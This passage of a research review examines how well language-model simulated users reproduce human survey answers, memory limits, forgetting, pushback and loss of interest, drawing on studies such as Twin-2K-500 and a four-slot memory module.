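|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | about 0.75 |
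| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A guess that ignores the person already gets a normalised accuracy of about 0.75, so 0.88 is further from perfect than it sounds. Demographic details close almost none of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, while the interview closes about half of it and the interview and survey together close about two-thirds.

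The extra information also reduced excess coherence. The average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 among simulations built from demographics and 0.21 among those built from interviews and surveys. But the simulations were much too steady. When Park and colleagues ran 200 of them twice, the simulations repeated 95% to 96% of their survey answers, while the 200 people they were based on repeated 80%. This steadiness may have raised the accuracy score, as in the example of the customer who nearly always accepts gift wrapping.

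The interviews did not improve predictions of how people played the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when everyone was predicted to make the average choice. This is discouraging for simulating shoppers, who make choices as well as state opinions.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, also used people's own answers to build "digital twins". They surveyed 2,058 Americans four times, with more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The last survey repeated 88 questions, including classic experiments on biased judgment and a shopping task with 40 products. The twins, built with the small model GPT-4.1-mini, predicted the answers to these 88 questions from each person's other answers. They were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for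 people answering a second time, a ratio of 88%.

This measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses, so a simulator can score well by staying near the average. On a question with more than two options, the score is one minus the distance between the prediction and the answer, taken as a fraction of the scale's length. Predicting 4 on a seven-point scale scores at least 50% whatever the person answers, and 83% if the person answers 3 or 5.

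That is largely what the twins did, according to Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They recalculated the twins' accuracy as 72.7%. Predicting each person's answer from the average of other people's answers scored 75.6%, although it used no information about that person. The average also beat the language model in the three other data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

To find out what the twins missed, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the question's average and the person's departure from it. Because the participants had answered twice, the researchers could also estimate how much of the variance in these departures was lasting and how much was noise. The lasting share was 61.2%, so a perfect simulator could explain that much, while the twins explained 5.3%.

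Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points of lasting variance come from some people being generally easier to please than others. The other 54.8 points come from people's reactions to specific questions, such as a customer's dislike of chrome lamps. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Much of what the twins missed is therefore predictable in principle.

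Richer personas helped slightly. In related studies with people from the same pool, a GPT-4.1 simulator explained 0.1% of the variance in departures with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier answers. A simple statistical model using the same records explained 9.0%. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the questions, but its result shows that the records contained more information than the language model used.

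Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers, widened the spread of the simulated answers in these studies from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But it also more than halved the share of question-specific differences between people that the simulator recovered. After fine-tuning, the simulated answers varied from person to person about as much as real answers do, but the differences matched those between the actual people less closely.

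A persona built from a few facts may contain too little information to predict a person's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, position and sector, and compared the predicted answers to 68 questions about work with the real ones. Fourteen of the models return a probability for every option, which is a fairer test than a single guess when people are inconsistent. All fourteen predicted individuals' answers less well than the frequencies of other employees' answers did. The 11 facts are themselves weak predictors, since even a regression on them improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%.

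Newer models did not solve the problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 47 ordinary text-generating models on how well they reproduced the survey as a whole. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored clearly below an earlier one.

### Why the results conflict

Toubia and colleagues found the twins 88% as accurate as people's own second answers, but Tianyi Peng and colleagues, who used the same twins in 19 new studies, found that the twins' answers barely distinguished one participant from another. Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to how the twins were scored. For each question, Peng's team calculated the correlation between predicted and real answers across people. That correlation was only about 0.20, and predicting the average answer for everyone cannot raise it.

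Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with newer models. Six models were 68% to 72% accurate on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than those from random answers. Correlations across questions within one person were much higher, because a model can produce high ones by predicting which questions most people agree with.

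Scoring does not explain why Park and colleagues did so much better. Their simulations beat the most common answer by 10 to 13 points, and their correlations across people were also high. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation was 0.64 for simulations built from interviews and surveys, compared with 0.76 for people's own retest. Their correlation corrects for coarse answer scales, which makes it somewhat higher than an ordinary one, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.20. The newer model is not the main reason either, since GPT-4o reached 65.6% with the interviews alone.

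A better explanation is how closely the questions matched what the simulator had been told. Park's interviews and surveys covered religion, work, politics and family, as does the General Social Survey. By the researchers' count, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. The held-out Twin-2K-500 questions were mostly puzzles and experiments unlike the rest of the survey.

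Evidence within each study supports this. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins recovered a fair amount of the question-specific differences on ten questions about government policies but almost none on the other 29. In Park's money games, the correlation across people within a game averaged 0.11, as weak as any in the studies of the twins. Zhang and Ma found that the answers most relevant to personality predicted people's results on a personality test nearly as well as everything known about them did.

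A record of earlier lamp purchases is probably more useful for simulating a shopper than a two-hour life story, but the simulated shopper may still be wrong about delivery if the record doesn't cover it.

The twins also lacked some typical human errors. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, compared with 4% of the twins. In a guessing task, every twin chose the best strategy, but only about 30% of people did. The twins reproduced about half of the classic effects. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the count ranged from 5 to 11 out of 16, depending on the model. Where all the twins give the same sensible answer, adding detail to their personas has not produced the variety found in people.

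### Self-descriptions and behaviour in a long conversation

Questionnaires may give too favourable a picture of how well a model keeps to a persona in conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. Each model then had an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner that asked simple questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire as its character, and three of the seven models, as observers, rated the symptoms visible in the conversation so far. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

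Between turns 6 and 18, the average score from the self-descriptions rose by 0.2 points for the high-symptom personas and did not change for the moderate ones. Over the same turns, the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones. The fall for high-symptom personas ranged from 1.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 with GPT-5.1. Each observer rating covered the whole conversation up to that turn, so the later turns on their own may have shown a larger decline.

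The ratings are reasonably credible. Five psychologists rated 20 short texts by the simulated people, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the model raters. But each text was a single account of a working day, not a long conversation, and the model raters agreed with one another less as the conversations went on.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did not put real people through the same conversation, so the decline may be realistic. Someone with ADHD might also show fewer signs of it after a while with a patient listener. But the experiment does show that a steady questionnaire score is poor evidence of steady behaviour. For example, a simulated customer meant to be impatient may still tick "very impatient" after 18 turns, even while waiting politely for the agent to finish.

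## Forgetting in people and in simulated users

Within an hour of a conversation, people cannot recall most of what they said and heard. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, had students talk in pairs for five minutes at a time about music, television and life in Nashville, then showed them a 20-minute video about astrophysics. In a surprise test, the students wrote down as much of each conversation as they could. They recalled about 30% of the ideas they had expressed and 23% of their partner's. Nearly everything they wrote down was accurate. The test probably exaggerates their forgetting, since a reminder might have brought some of it back. A customer who cannot list everything the agent told her about delivery may still recognise it when she sees it again.

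People forget partly because working memory, which holds the information they are using at the moment, is small. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates chunks with digits. Most people can hold only about seven unrelated digits, such as 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, but they can hold the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 as four familiar numbers. People who are prevented from silently repeating the material recall only about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*.

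Over longer periods, people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Hermann Ebbinghaus found this forgetting curve in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The results were similar to Ebbinghaus's, although the curve probably has an upward jump at about one day. Experiments with syllable lists can show how the rate of forgetting changes over time, but not how much a customer would forget of a chat about lamps.

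A language model with the transcript in its input has neither limitation. As Oh and Linzen (2026) point out, it can accurately recall particular words from many pages earlier.

### The same memory tests for people and models

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, measured the gap by giving ten memory tests to 50 American adults and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The participants had up to an hour. In five of the tests, they had to:

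- repeat a list of digits
- repeat a list of digits backwards
- say whether a letter matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier
- say whether a word had already appeared
- keep track of who lived in which city as people moved

In the other five, participants spent one to five minutes studying a factual passage, a story, a map or a set of crafting rules. They then answered questions about it from memory or, in one test, retold the story.

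People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list in the test. People answered about 7 out of 10 questions on the factual passage correctly, and the models answered nearly all correctly. The exceptions to this near-perfect performance don't look like human forgetting. On the letter-matching test, one model scored 0% and people scored 87%. Since that test has only two possible answers, the model more likely failed to follow the required format than forgot the letters.

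To compare all the scores instead of just the averages, Wang and colleagues calculated a "humanlikeness" score, which is one minus the Wasserstein distance between people's scores and the model's. Identical sets of scores would give 1. The distance pairs the lowest of the 50 people's scores with the lowest from 50 runs of the model, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then takes the average gap as a fraction of the range of possible scores. On the digit test, the average gap was about 13 digits, or roughly two-thirds of the range, so the models' humanlikeness was only 0.32.

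Asking the models to be forgetful changed little. One prompt told the model that it was simulating a participant in a psychology experiment. Another added that humans have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. Averaged over the ten tests, the first prompt changed humanlikeness by between −0.002 and +0.035, depending on the model, and the second by between 0 and +0.13. Even with the reminder about limited memory, five of the nine models repeated all 20 digits. One model, a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers, forgot too much and repeated only 4.3 digits. The prompts worked better when the models retold a story, with most becoming noticeably more like people.

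Examples of human behaviour helped GPT-5.4 imitate people only on the test the examples came from. When the researchers showed it the complete results of five participants on the digit test, it imitated people better on that test. Results from the word test made little difference to how well it imitated people on the digit test, although both tests measure working memory. A developer using this method to simulate customers would probably need examples of people forgetting things in customer-service chats.

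Even extensive training on human data may not make a model forget as people do. Centaur's developers trained it to predict human behaviour using the results of a large set of psychology experiments. O'Grady (2025) describes critics' objection that it recalls far too many digits, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory considerably different from people's.

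### A memory with four slots

Wang and colleagues had more success when they took the text away from the model. Their memory module, based on Cowan's estimate of four chunks, works as follows:

1. **Encode.** The model reads the material and decides what to remember. Its prompt tells it to keep one small, meaningful chunk in each slot and to accept that the rest will be lost.
2. **Store.** The model writes a short note, with a label, in each of up to four slots. It can overwrite or delete a note, but the program rejects a fifth.
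3. **Discard.** The program removes the original material from the model's input.
4. **Answer.** The program gives the model a question and the notes, and the model answers from those alone.

Suppose a simulated customer reads a message from the agent about three lamps. She might use three slots for their prices and the fourth for her wish for a dimmer lamp. If the agent then asked which lamp she wanted, she would no longer know how bright each one was and would have to ask.

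The module raised average humanlikeness by between 0.05 and 0.26, depending on the model. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Humanlikeness with no instruction to act human | Change when told to simulate a person | Change when also reminded of limited memory | Change with the four-slot module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
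| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 0.62 | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The limit works only if the model follows it. The prompt allowed one to three digits per slot, so four slots should have held at most 12. But GPT-5.4 repeated 19 digits and Claude Opus 4.6 repeated 20, so they must have stored more than three digits in some slots.

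Some of the improvement is also less impressive than it looks. With the module, Llama 3 8B could not repeat even the shortest list of digits, giving it a span of 0. Its humanlikeness on that test still rose from 0.32 to 0.68, because the human average is 6.88, which is closer to 0 than to the model's span of 20 without the module. The score depends on how much a model gets wrong compared with people, regardless of which mistakes it makes.

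### Different kinds of mistakes

Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the wrong answers on the digit test. People's wrong answers had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models prompted to have a limited memory. These models often reproduced a long list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, such as an 8 in place of the 0 in 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9. Models with the four-slot module tended to stop early, giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. People rarely make either kind of mistake.

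When one digit was wrong, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time for people, 56.1% for the prompted models and 94.1% for models with the module. People tend to get several digits in a row wrong but sometimes recall later ones correctly. The prompted models' mistakes were more isolated, while a model that stops early gets every later digit wrong.

These differences could matter when an agent asks for an order number. If the simulated customer leaves off the last four digits, the agent can see that the number is too short. But if a real customer gets several digits wrong and the length is right, the agent has to look the number up, find nothing or someone else's order, and work out what went wrong.

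### Predicting what people will remember

A simulator with a realistic memory should also predict which explanations people will remember. To test this, Wang and colleagues wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each: one in simple language, one in harder language, one that repeated the important facts and one with irrelevant details added. Each of 100 people read one version of one biography for three minutes, then answered ten questions from memory. The researchers repeatedly picked two of the 40 texts and checked whether the simulator and the human readers did better on the same one.

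The best simulator, Llama 3 8B with the four-slot module, was right in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and about 47% for the same model without the module. The improvement was not consistent across models, and even the best simulator ranked the four kinds of text in a different order than people did.

An average of only 2.5 people read each text, so chance strongly influenced which texts seemed easy. Even a perfect simulator would have disagreed with these readers on some pairs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the module.

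### More capable models and false memories

Newer and more capable models have not proved better at forgetting like people. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. The pupils answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who might make mistakes, got at least 95% right. Within each model family, the more capable version usually scored higher.

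Balog and Bakken then had the models write down up to four facts from each text and answer from those alone. This reduced the gap between the simulated and real pupils' average scores from 28.5 percentage points to about 3 with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and from 29 to 13 with GPT-5.4. However, it did not make the same questions hard for the models as for the pupils. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two halves of the pupils, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 between the pupils and the models with four facts. Random guessing had a higher correlation with the pupils, 0.41, probably because questions with several correct answers are hard to guess and were also hard for the pupils.

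*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) found the same problem with 27 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. In the study, 201 American adults listened once to short recordings about made-up things, such as a fruit called the Mirelon, and immediately answered questions. The models received transcripts. People got 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Saying each fact twice raised their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2 points.

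With the full transcript, models were too accurate and showed almost none of these effects, whatever the prompt. Limiting their memory helped. Some combinations of model and settings matched people's overall accuracy and the size of both effects, so they had both level fidelity and effect fidelity in this narrow setting. But the closest matches came from a method in which the model listed about twelve facts and the program kept four at random. Balog and Bakken also found that keeping random facts worked about as well as letting the model choose. The improvement therefore seems to come from how much the model loses, not from a human-like choice of what to keep.

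No model came close to matching people on which questions were hard. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.94 between two halves of the human group. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.58, for Qwen3-4B, a small and fairly old model. For GPT-6 Sol, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to 0.39, depending on the method.

One reason is that people often remember things that are false. Listeners selected at least one false statement in 28.7% of their answers. They selected false statements more often when they had also heard about a similar fruit, whereas the typical model just selected fewer true ones. Some of the human errors may have come from mishearing unfamiliar names, which the models were given as text. The students in the conversation study were so accurate because they could leave out anything they weren't sure of, while a list of plausible options encourages people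 to guess.

An agent has to treat a customer who has forgotten something differently from one who misremembers it. A customer who has forgotten the delivery charge will probably ask about it. One who wrongly remembers a promise of free delivery may not mention it until she sees the bill, and then the agent has to correct her tactfully. Simulated customers who only have gaps in their memory don't test how the agent handles a customer's false memories.

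### Forgetting over days

Wang and colleagues ran their tests in a single session of up to an hour, and Leong and colleagues' listeners answered as soon as each recording ended. Neither study can show what people forget over several days, or whether they remember what they told an assistant.

Studies suggest that people forget most of what is said in ordinary conversation. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recalled 17% of their own contributions and 13% of their partner's after a week. In another, participants recalled only 6% and 3% after three or four days. The conversations and methods differed, so these results cannot be combined into a forgetting curve.

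Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, studied what people remember of working with a chatbot. They had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, doing each step either alone or with the chatbot. A week later, the participants recognised 87% of the solutions they had worked on, but also claimed to remember 27% of solutions they had never seen. When they recognised a solution, they correctly said whether the idea had come from them or from work with the chatbot 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

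People were worst at identifying where an idea came from when the chatbot had supplied it and they had written the sentence themselves. They were right only an estimated 38% of the time, so they usually thought the chatbot's idea was their own. They also overestimated their accuracy. A returning customer might therefore sincerely insist that she had asked for a lamp that the agent had suggested.

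People also forget their own instructions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who could not remember the instructions they had given the assistant and asked it to repeat them. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often people forget their instructions.

Simulated users don't yet reproduce this kind of forgetting. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether assistants keep up with users' changing preferences over weeks and months. The program that generates its conversations keeps a complete record of the user's details after every session. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of simulated learners, concludes that they still don't reproduce real students' spontaneous mistakes and long-term memory.

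Restricting a model's memory does not necessarily produce a forgetting curve, as an experiment in *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) shows. The experiment put Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 100,000 words long. The model played an assistant, but a developer could give a simulated user the same kind of memory. Every night the model rewrote its notes, and the program limited their length using estimates of human recall. The limit left room for 15% of a day's text after one night and 6.5% after ten.

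At the end, the model correctly answered 76% of questions about things users had told it. Its accuracy on conversations from one to ten nights earlier varied between 59% and 89%, but did not fall steadily as the conversations got older. The program deleted minor details but never had to remove a whole item, so the model could keep most of what mattered by summarising it. Space for 15% of the words can evidently hold far more than 15% of the useful facts. Zou used only three conversation histories and did not give people the same test.

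Zou also changed the transcripts before the model made its notes. When 40% of the messages contained plausible false details, recall fell to 60%, and the model often stored the false details as facts even when the correct ones appeared elsewhere. The same technique could give a simulated customer false memories as well as gaps in memory. To make these errors realistic, a developer would need to know which details real customers get wrong, and after how long.

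## Changing one's mind during a conversation

People change their minds in a conversation because someone gives them a reason to, or because they stop caring. Suppose the customer with the desk lamp says a dim lamp is better for her eyes, and the agent replies that reading in poor light will tire them. She may defend her view, accept the agent's point, or ignore the remark and ask about delivery. By the time the agent recommends a third lamp, she may have decided her old one is good enough. A realistic simulated customer would do each of these things about as often as real customers do, and for the same reasons.

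### When the assistant disagrees

Real users push back more when an assistant disagrees with them than when it agrees, but at least one simulator does not. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) picked out replies from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view that the user had stated as their own. The model GPT-6-Luna read each conversation through that reply and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one. A language-model judge labelled each message without being told whether it came from a real or simulated user. The judge counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own view.

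Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The stance gap, D, is the difference between the simulator's change in behaviour and people's:

D = (simulator's rate after challenges − simulator's rate after endorsements) − (people's rate after challenges − people's rate after endorsements)

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

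A simulator with a D of zero changes its behaviour as much as people do, and one with a negative D changes it less. D therefore measures effect fidelity, not level fidelity. Based on 1,777 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for Luna's D is −17 to −8 points.

Nearly four in five real users did not push back after a challenge, but the assistant had not necessarily persuaded them. Some changed the subject. Real users did this in 6% to 10% of their messages, while the simulators never did, possibly because of the prompt. Others left without replying, and the main figures exclude them. In a random sample of 300 conversations, Huang counted leaving as not pushing back, and the gap widened to −17 points.

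The size of the gap also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed the assistant had misunderstood the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. The model Claude read 40 of these messages for Huang and found that about half insisted on the original request in other words. Most of the others reinterpreted the request, often by adding something the user had never mentioned. In a transcript, that would look like a person contradicting what they had said earlier. If 30% to 50% of the messages claiming a misunderstanding count as pushback, the stance gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them do, it disappears.

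There are other reasons to treat the figure of −12 as approximate. This is one author's observational study, and the assistant did not challenge or endorse users at random. Huang found the challenges and the endorsements by different methods, and the two sets differ in topic and date. In the largest batch found by a single method, the gap was −8 points, with an interval that almost reached zero. No human labelled the messages. With a second language-model judge, the gap was also negative in a sample of 100 conversations, but with a third it was +2 points. The challenges were also unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back.

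### Reacting to errors more than to disagreement

Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right. Huang had a language model judge whether each challenge was correct. For endorsements, the model judged whether the user's view was correct.

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Luna's pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
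| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The correctness effect is the increase in pushback when the assistant is wrong. It was about 5 points for real users in both situations, but 28 points for Luna after challenges and 42 after endorsements. Luna's overall pushback rates in the two situations were equal because two differences roughly cancelled out. Luna pushed back slightly more after a challenge when the assistant was right, but more after an endorsement when the assistant was wrong.

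When the assistant endorses a user's mistaken view, a simulator that pushes back is arguing against the view it is supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever while the hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite time was only an artefact of the coordinate system. Claude read 20 conversations of this kind and found that Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten of them. None of the real users did.

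This change of mind is odd because the simulated user abandons a view just after someone has agreed with it. It could also make an agent's mistakes look less serious than they are. If a shopping agent wrongly agreed that a lamp was dimmable, and shoppers behaved like the WildChat users, about one real customer in eight would object. Luna would object more than half the time, giving the agent a chance to correct itself.

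The contrast with people may be smaller than it appears in the table. Huang did not plan this analysis in advance, and the model that judged correctness belongs to the same family as Luna, so the two may tend to judge the same claims true. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the challenges instead, Luna's pushback rose from 25% when the assistant was right to 50% when it was wrong, and real users' pushback also rose, from 14% to 27%.

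### Other simulators and two attempted fixes

Not all simulators share Luna's insensitivity to disagreement. Huang ran a second GPT model on nearly all the conversations and three Claude models on about 200.

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
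| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

In the matching real conversations, people pushed back after about 20% of challenges and 8% to 9% of endorsements. Sonnet and Opus had a similar gap between the two rates, but they pushed back at least twice as often as people did. Haiku's rates were closer to people's, but the sample was too small to tell whether its gap was closer to Luna's or to zero. Sol, Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong. Even two models from the same company can differ, so a developer would have to measure each simulator separately.

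Huang also tried two ways of fixing Luna. The first was to show it replies from three real users in similar situations. These were replies to a challenge if Luna was about to answer one, and replies to an endorsement otherwise. This lowered Luna's pushback to about 24%, closer to the human level, but it still pushed back equally often in both situations. Three real messages chosen at random worked just as well, so Luna evidently picked up from the examples how often people object, but not when they do.

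The second fix instructed Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then pushed back 12 points more after challenges than after endorsements, compared with 10 points for the real users in the same conversations. Nearly all the improvement came from Luna correcting its own character less often. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken view, Luna's pushback rate fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. When the assistant wrongly challenged the user, the rate hardly changed (53.7% to 52.0%), so Luna was still checking facts. Because the prompt told Luna what to react to, the result may show only that it follows instructions.

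### When the user loses interest

A customer can also change her mind without arguing. She may ask about a lamp, give shorter and shorter answers, and never come back. Chen uses the term decision fidelity for how well simulated users show interest, hesitation and resistance when real people facing a real choice do. A simulator could write exactly like a customer and still lack decision fidelity if it never lost interest.

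Chen's main test used 374 of the conversations between the matchmaking service's AI sales agent and its customers, about half of them with customers who eventually paid. Each teacher-forced probe worked as follows:

1. A program picked one of the customer's real messages, 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through that customer's side of the chat.
2. The simulator received the customer's profile and everything said before that message, and wrote its own version of the message.
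3. A language-model judge placed the real and simulated messages on the same scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
4. The program subtracted the real score from the simulated one.

Suppose a parent wrote "not now", which scores 0, and the simulator wrote "how much is it?", which scores 3. The bias at that probe is +3. If the simulator matches the parent's stage at the other two probes, the average bias for the conversation is +1.

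The average bias was +0.09 for customers who eventually bought, but +0.40 for those who did not. Chen calls this difference the disengagement deficit. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share that seemed to be considering a purchase was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones, while the share that seemed about to buy was 4.3% in both.

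The results were similar when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude as the simulator, and again when it replaced Claude as the judge. The second check matters because the measurement depends on the judge's labels. Using the same judge for the real and simulated messages removes any error that depends only on the conversation so far. But if, for example, the judge tends to label short messages as resistance and real customers write more curtly than simulated ones, the comparison would still be biased.

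Simulated customers also overreacted to sales pitches. After a neutral question from the agent, 3.5% of real messages and 4.7% of simulated ones suggested that the customer was considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%, about 42 points higher for real customers and 70 points higher for simulated ones. A developer who relied on the simulator would overestimate how much interest a pitch creates.

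### Why permission to leave was not enough

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator that it doesn't have to be interested. Chen told it that real parents may be cold, stall, change the subject or not answer, and that it should not feign interest out of politeness. The average bias across all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04 because the simulator became more reluctant with everyone. The bias for non-buyers fell to +0.10, while the bias for buyers went from +0.09 to −0.19, so the difference between the groups barely moved (from 0.30 to 0.29). (According to Chen, a gap also remained in ConvApparel, a study of simulated clothes shoppers that used a deliberately bad recommender, although its prompt told them to quit if too annoyed.)

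Chen argues that the simulator had the information it needed, because it was given the same conversation the customer read, but lacked a natural way of losing interest. However, the customer also knew things that were not in the conversation, such as how much money they could spare. The simulator was given only a profile and the chat so far, with no information about who would eventually pay.

Without that information, even a perfect simulator would have a different bias for buyers than for non-buyers. Imagine many parents with identical profiles and identical chats up to a certain point. Half are about to pay and write something that scores 4. The other half will not buy and write "busy", which scores 0. A simulator that reproduced this mix exactly would average 2 for both groups, so its bias would be −2 for buyers and +2 for non-buyers, a difference of 4 points. Chen's target of zero is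 therefore too strict, unless the chat already reveals who will buy.

The simulator with permission to lose interest fits this pattern quite well, with a small positive bias for non-buyers and a small negative one for buyers, but the ordinary simulator does not. A perfect simulator's errors would cancel out across all customers, while the ordinary simulator overstated interest by 0.24 on average. Buyers were also overrepresented in the sample, which should have made a perfect simulator appear to understate interest slightly. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary simulators make customers too interested on average, but weaker evidence that they are unusually bad at judging which customers should lose interest.

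The difference between the groups grew from 0.05 at the early probes to 0.15 in the middle and 0.71 near the end. Chen takes this as a sign that real customers' interest fades over time while the simulator's does not. That may be true, but real buyers and non-buyers also become easier to tell apart as the decision approaches, so the difference would grow even with a perfect simulator.

Two features of the probes probably make the simulator look better than it is. Chen placed them only where the real customer had written something, so the comparison leaves out the moments when customers go silent. Each probe also puts the simulator back into a real conversation, which stops its errors from building up. On the other hand, this is a single-author study of one company's customers, in a setting where parents often refuse indirectly, and people buying something like a lamp may be blunter.

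Chen suggests training simulators on real conversations in which customers lost interest, or using a separate program to set how willing the customer is. The second approach would let a developer choose the share of customers who leave, but the developer would still need real data to know what that share should be and what makes people leave.

### How far people and simulators move when persuaded

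Persuasion experiments measure changes of mind more directly, because they ask people for their view before and after they hear an argument. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, made the most useful comparison by simulating each person in their experiment. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their view again. Six models played each participant, given the person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, and the same three comments.

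The average simulated final view was within 0.12 points of the real average. The typical error for an individual was much larger, from 0.64 points with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 Mini had the closest average, only 0.01 points off, because its errors in the two directions cancelled out, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. Even the 0.64 error is hard to interpret, because people often kept their original view and a forecast that nobody would change might also have been fairly accurate.

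The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A moderate average change can therefore result from very different behaviour. For example, in a group of ten people, eight might not move and two might move by two points each, while in a group of ten simulated people, four might move by one point each. The average is the same, but an agent tested on the simulated people would never encounter anyone who had completely changed their mind.

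People also disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant it was playing. Its rankings barely correlated with those of the people it was imitating (−0.04 to +0.02). The wording of the statement being rated also affected some models. Gemini's support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of one, but by only 0.05 when it was against. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

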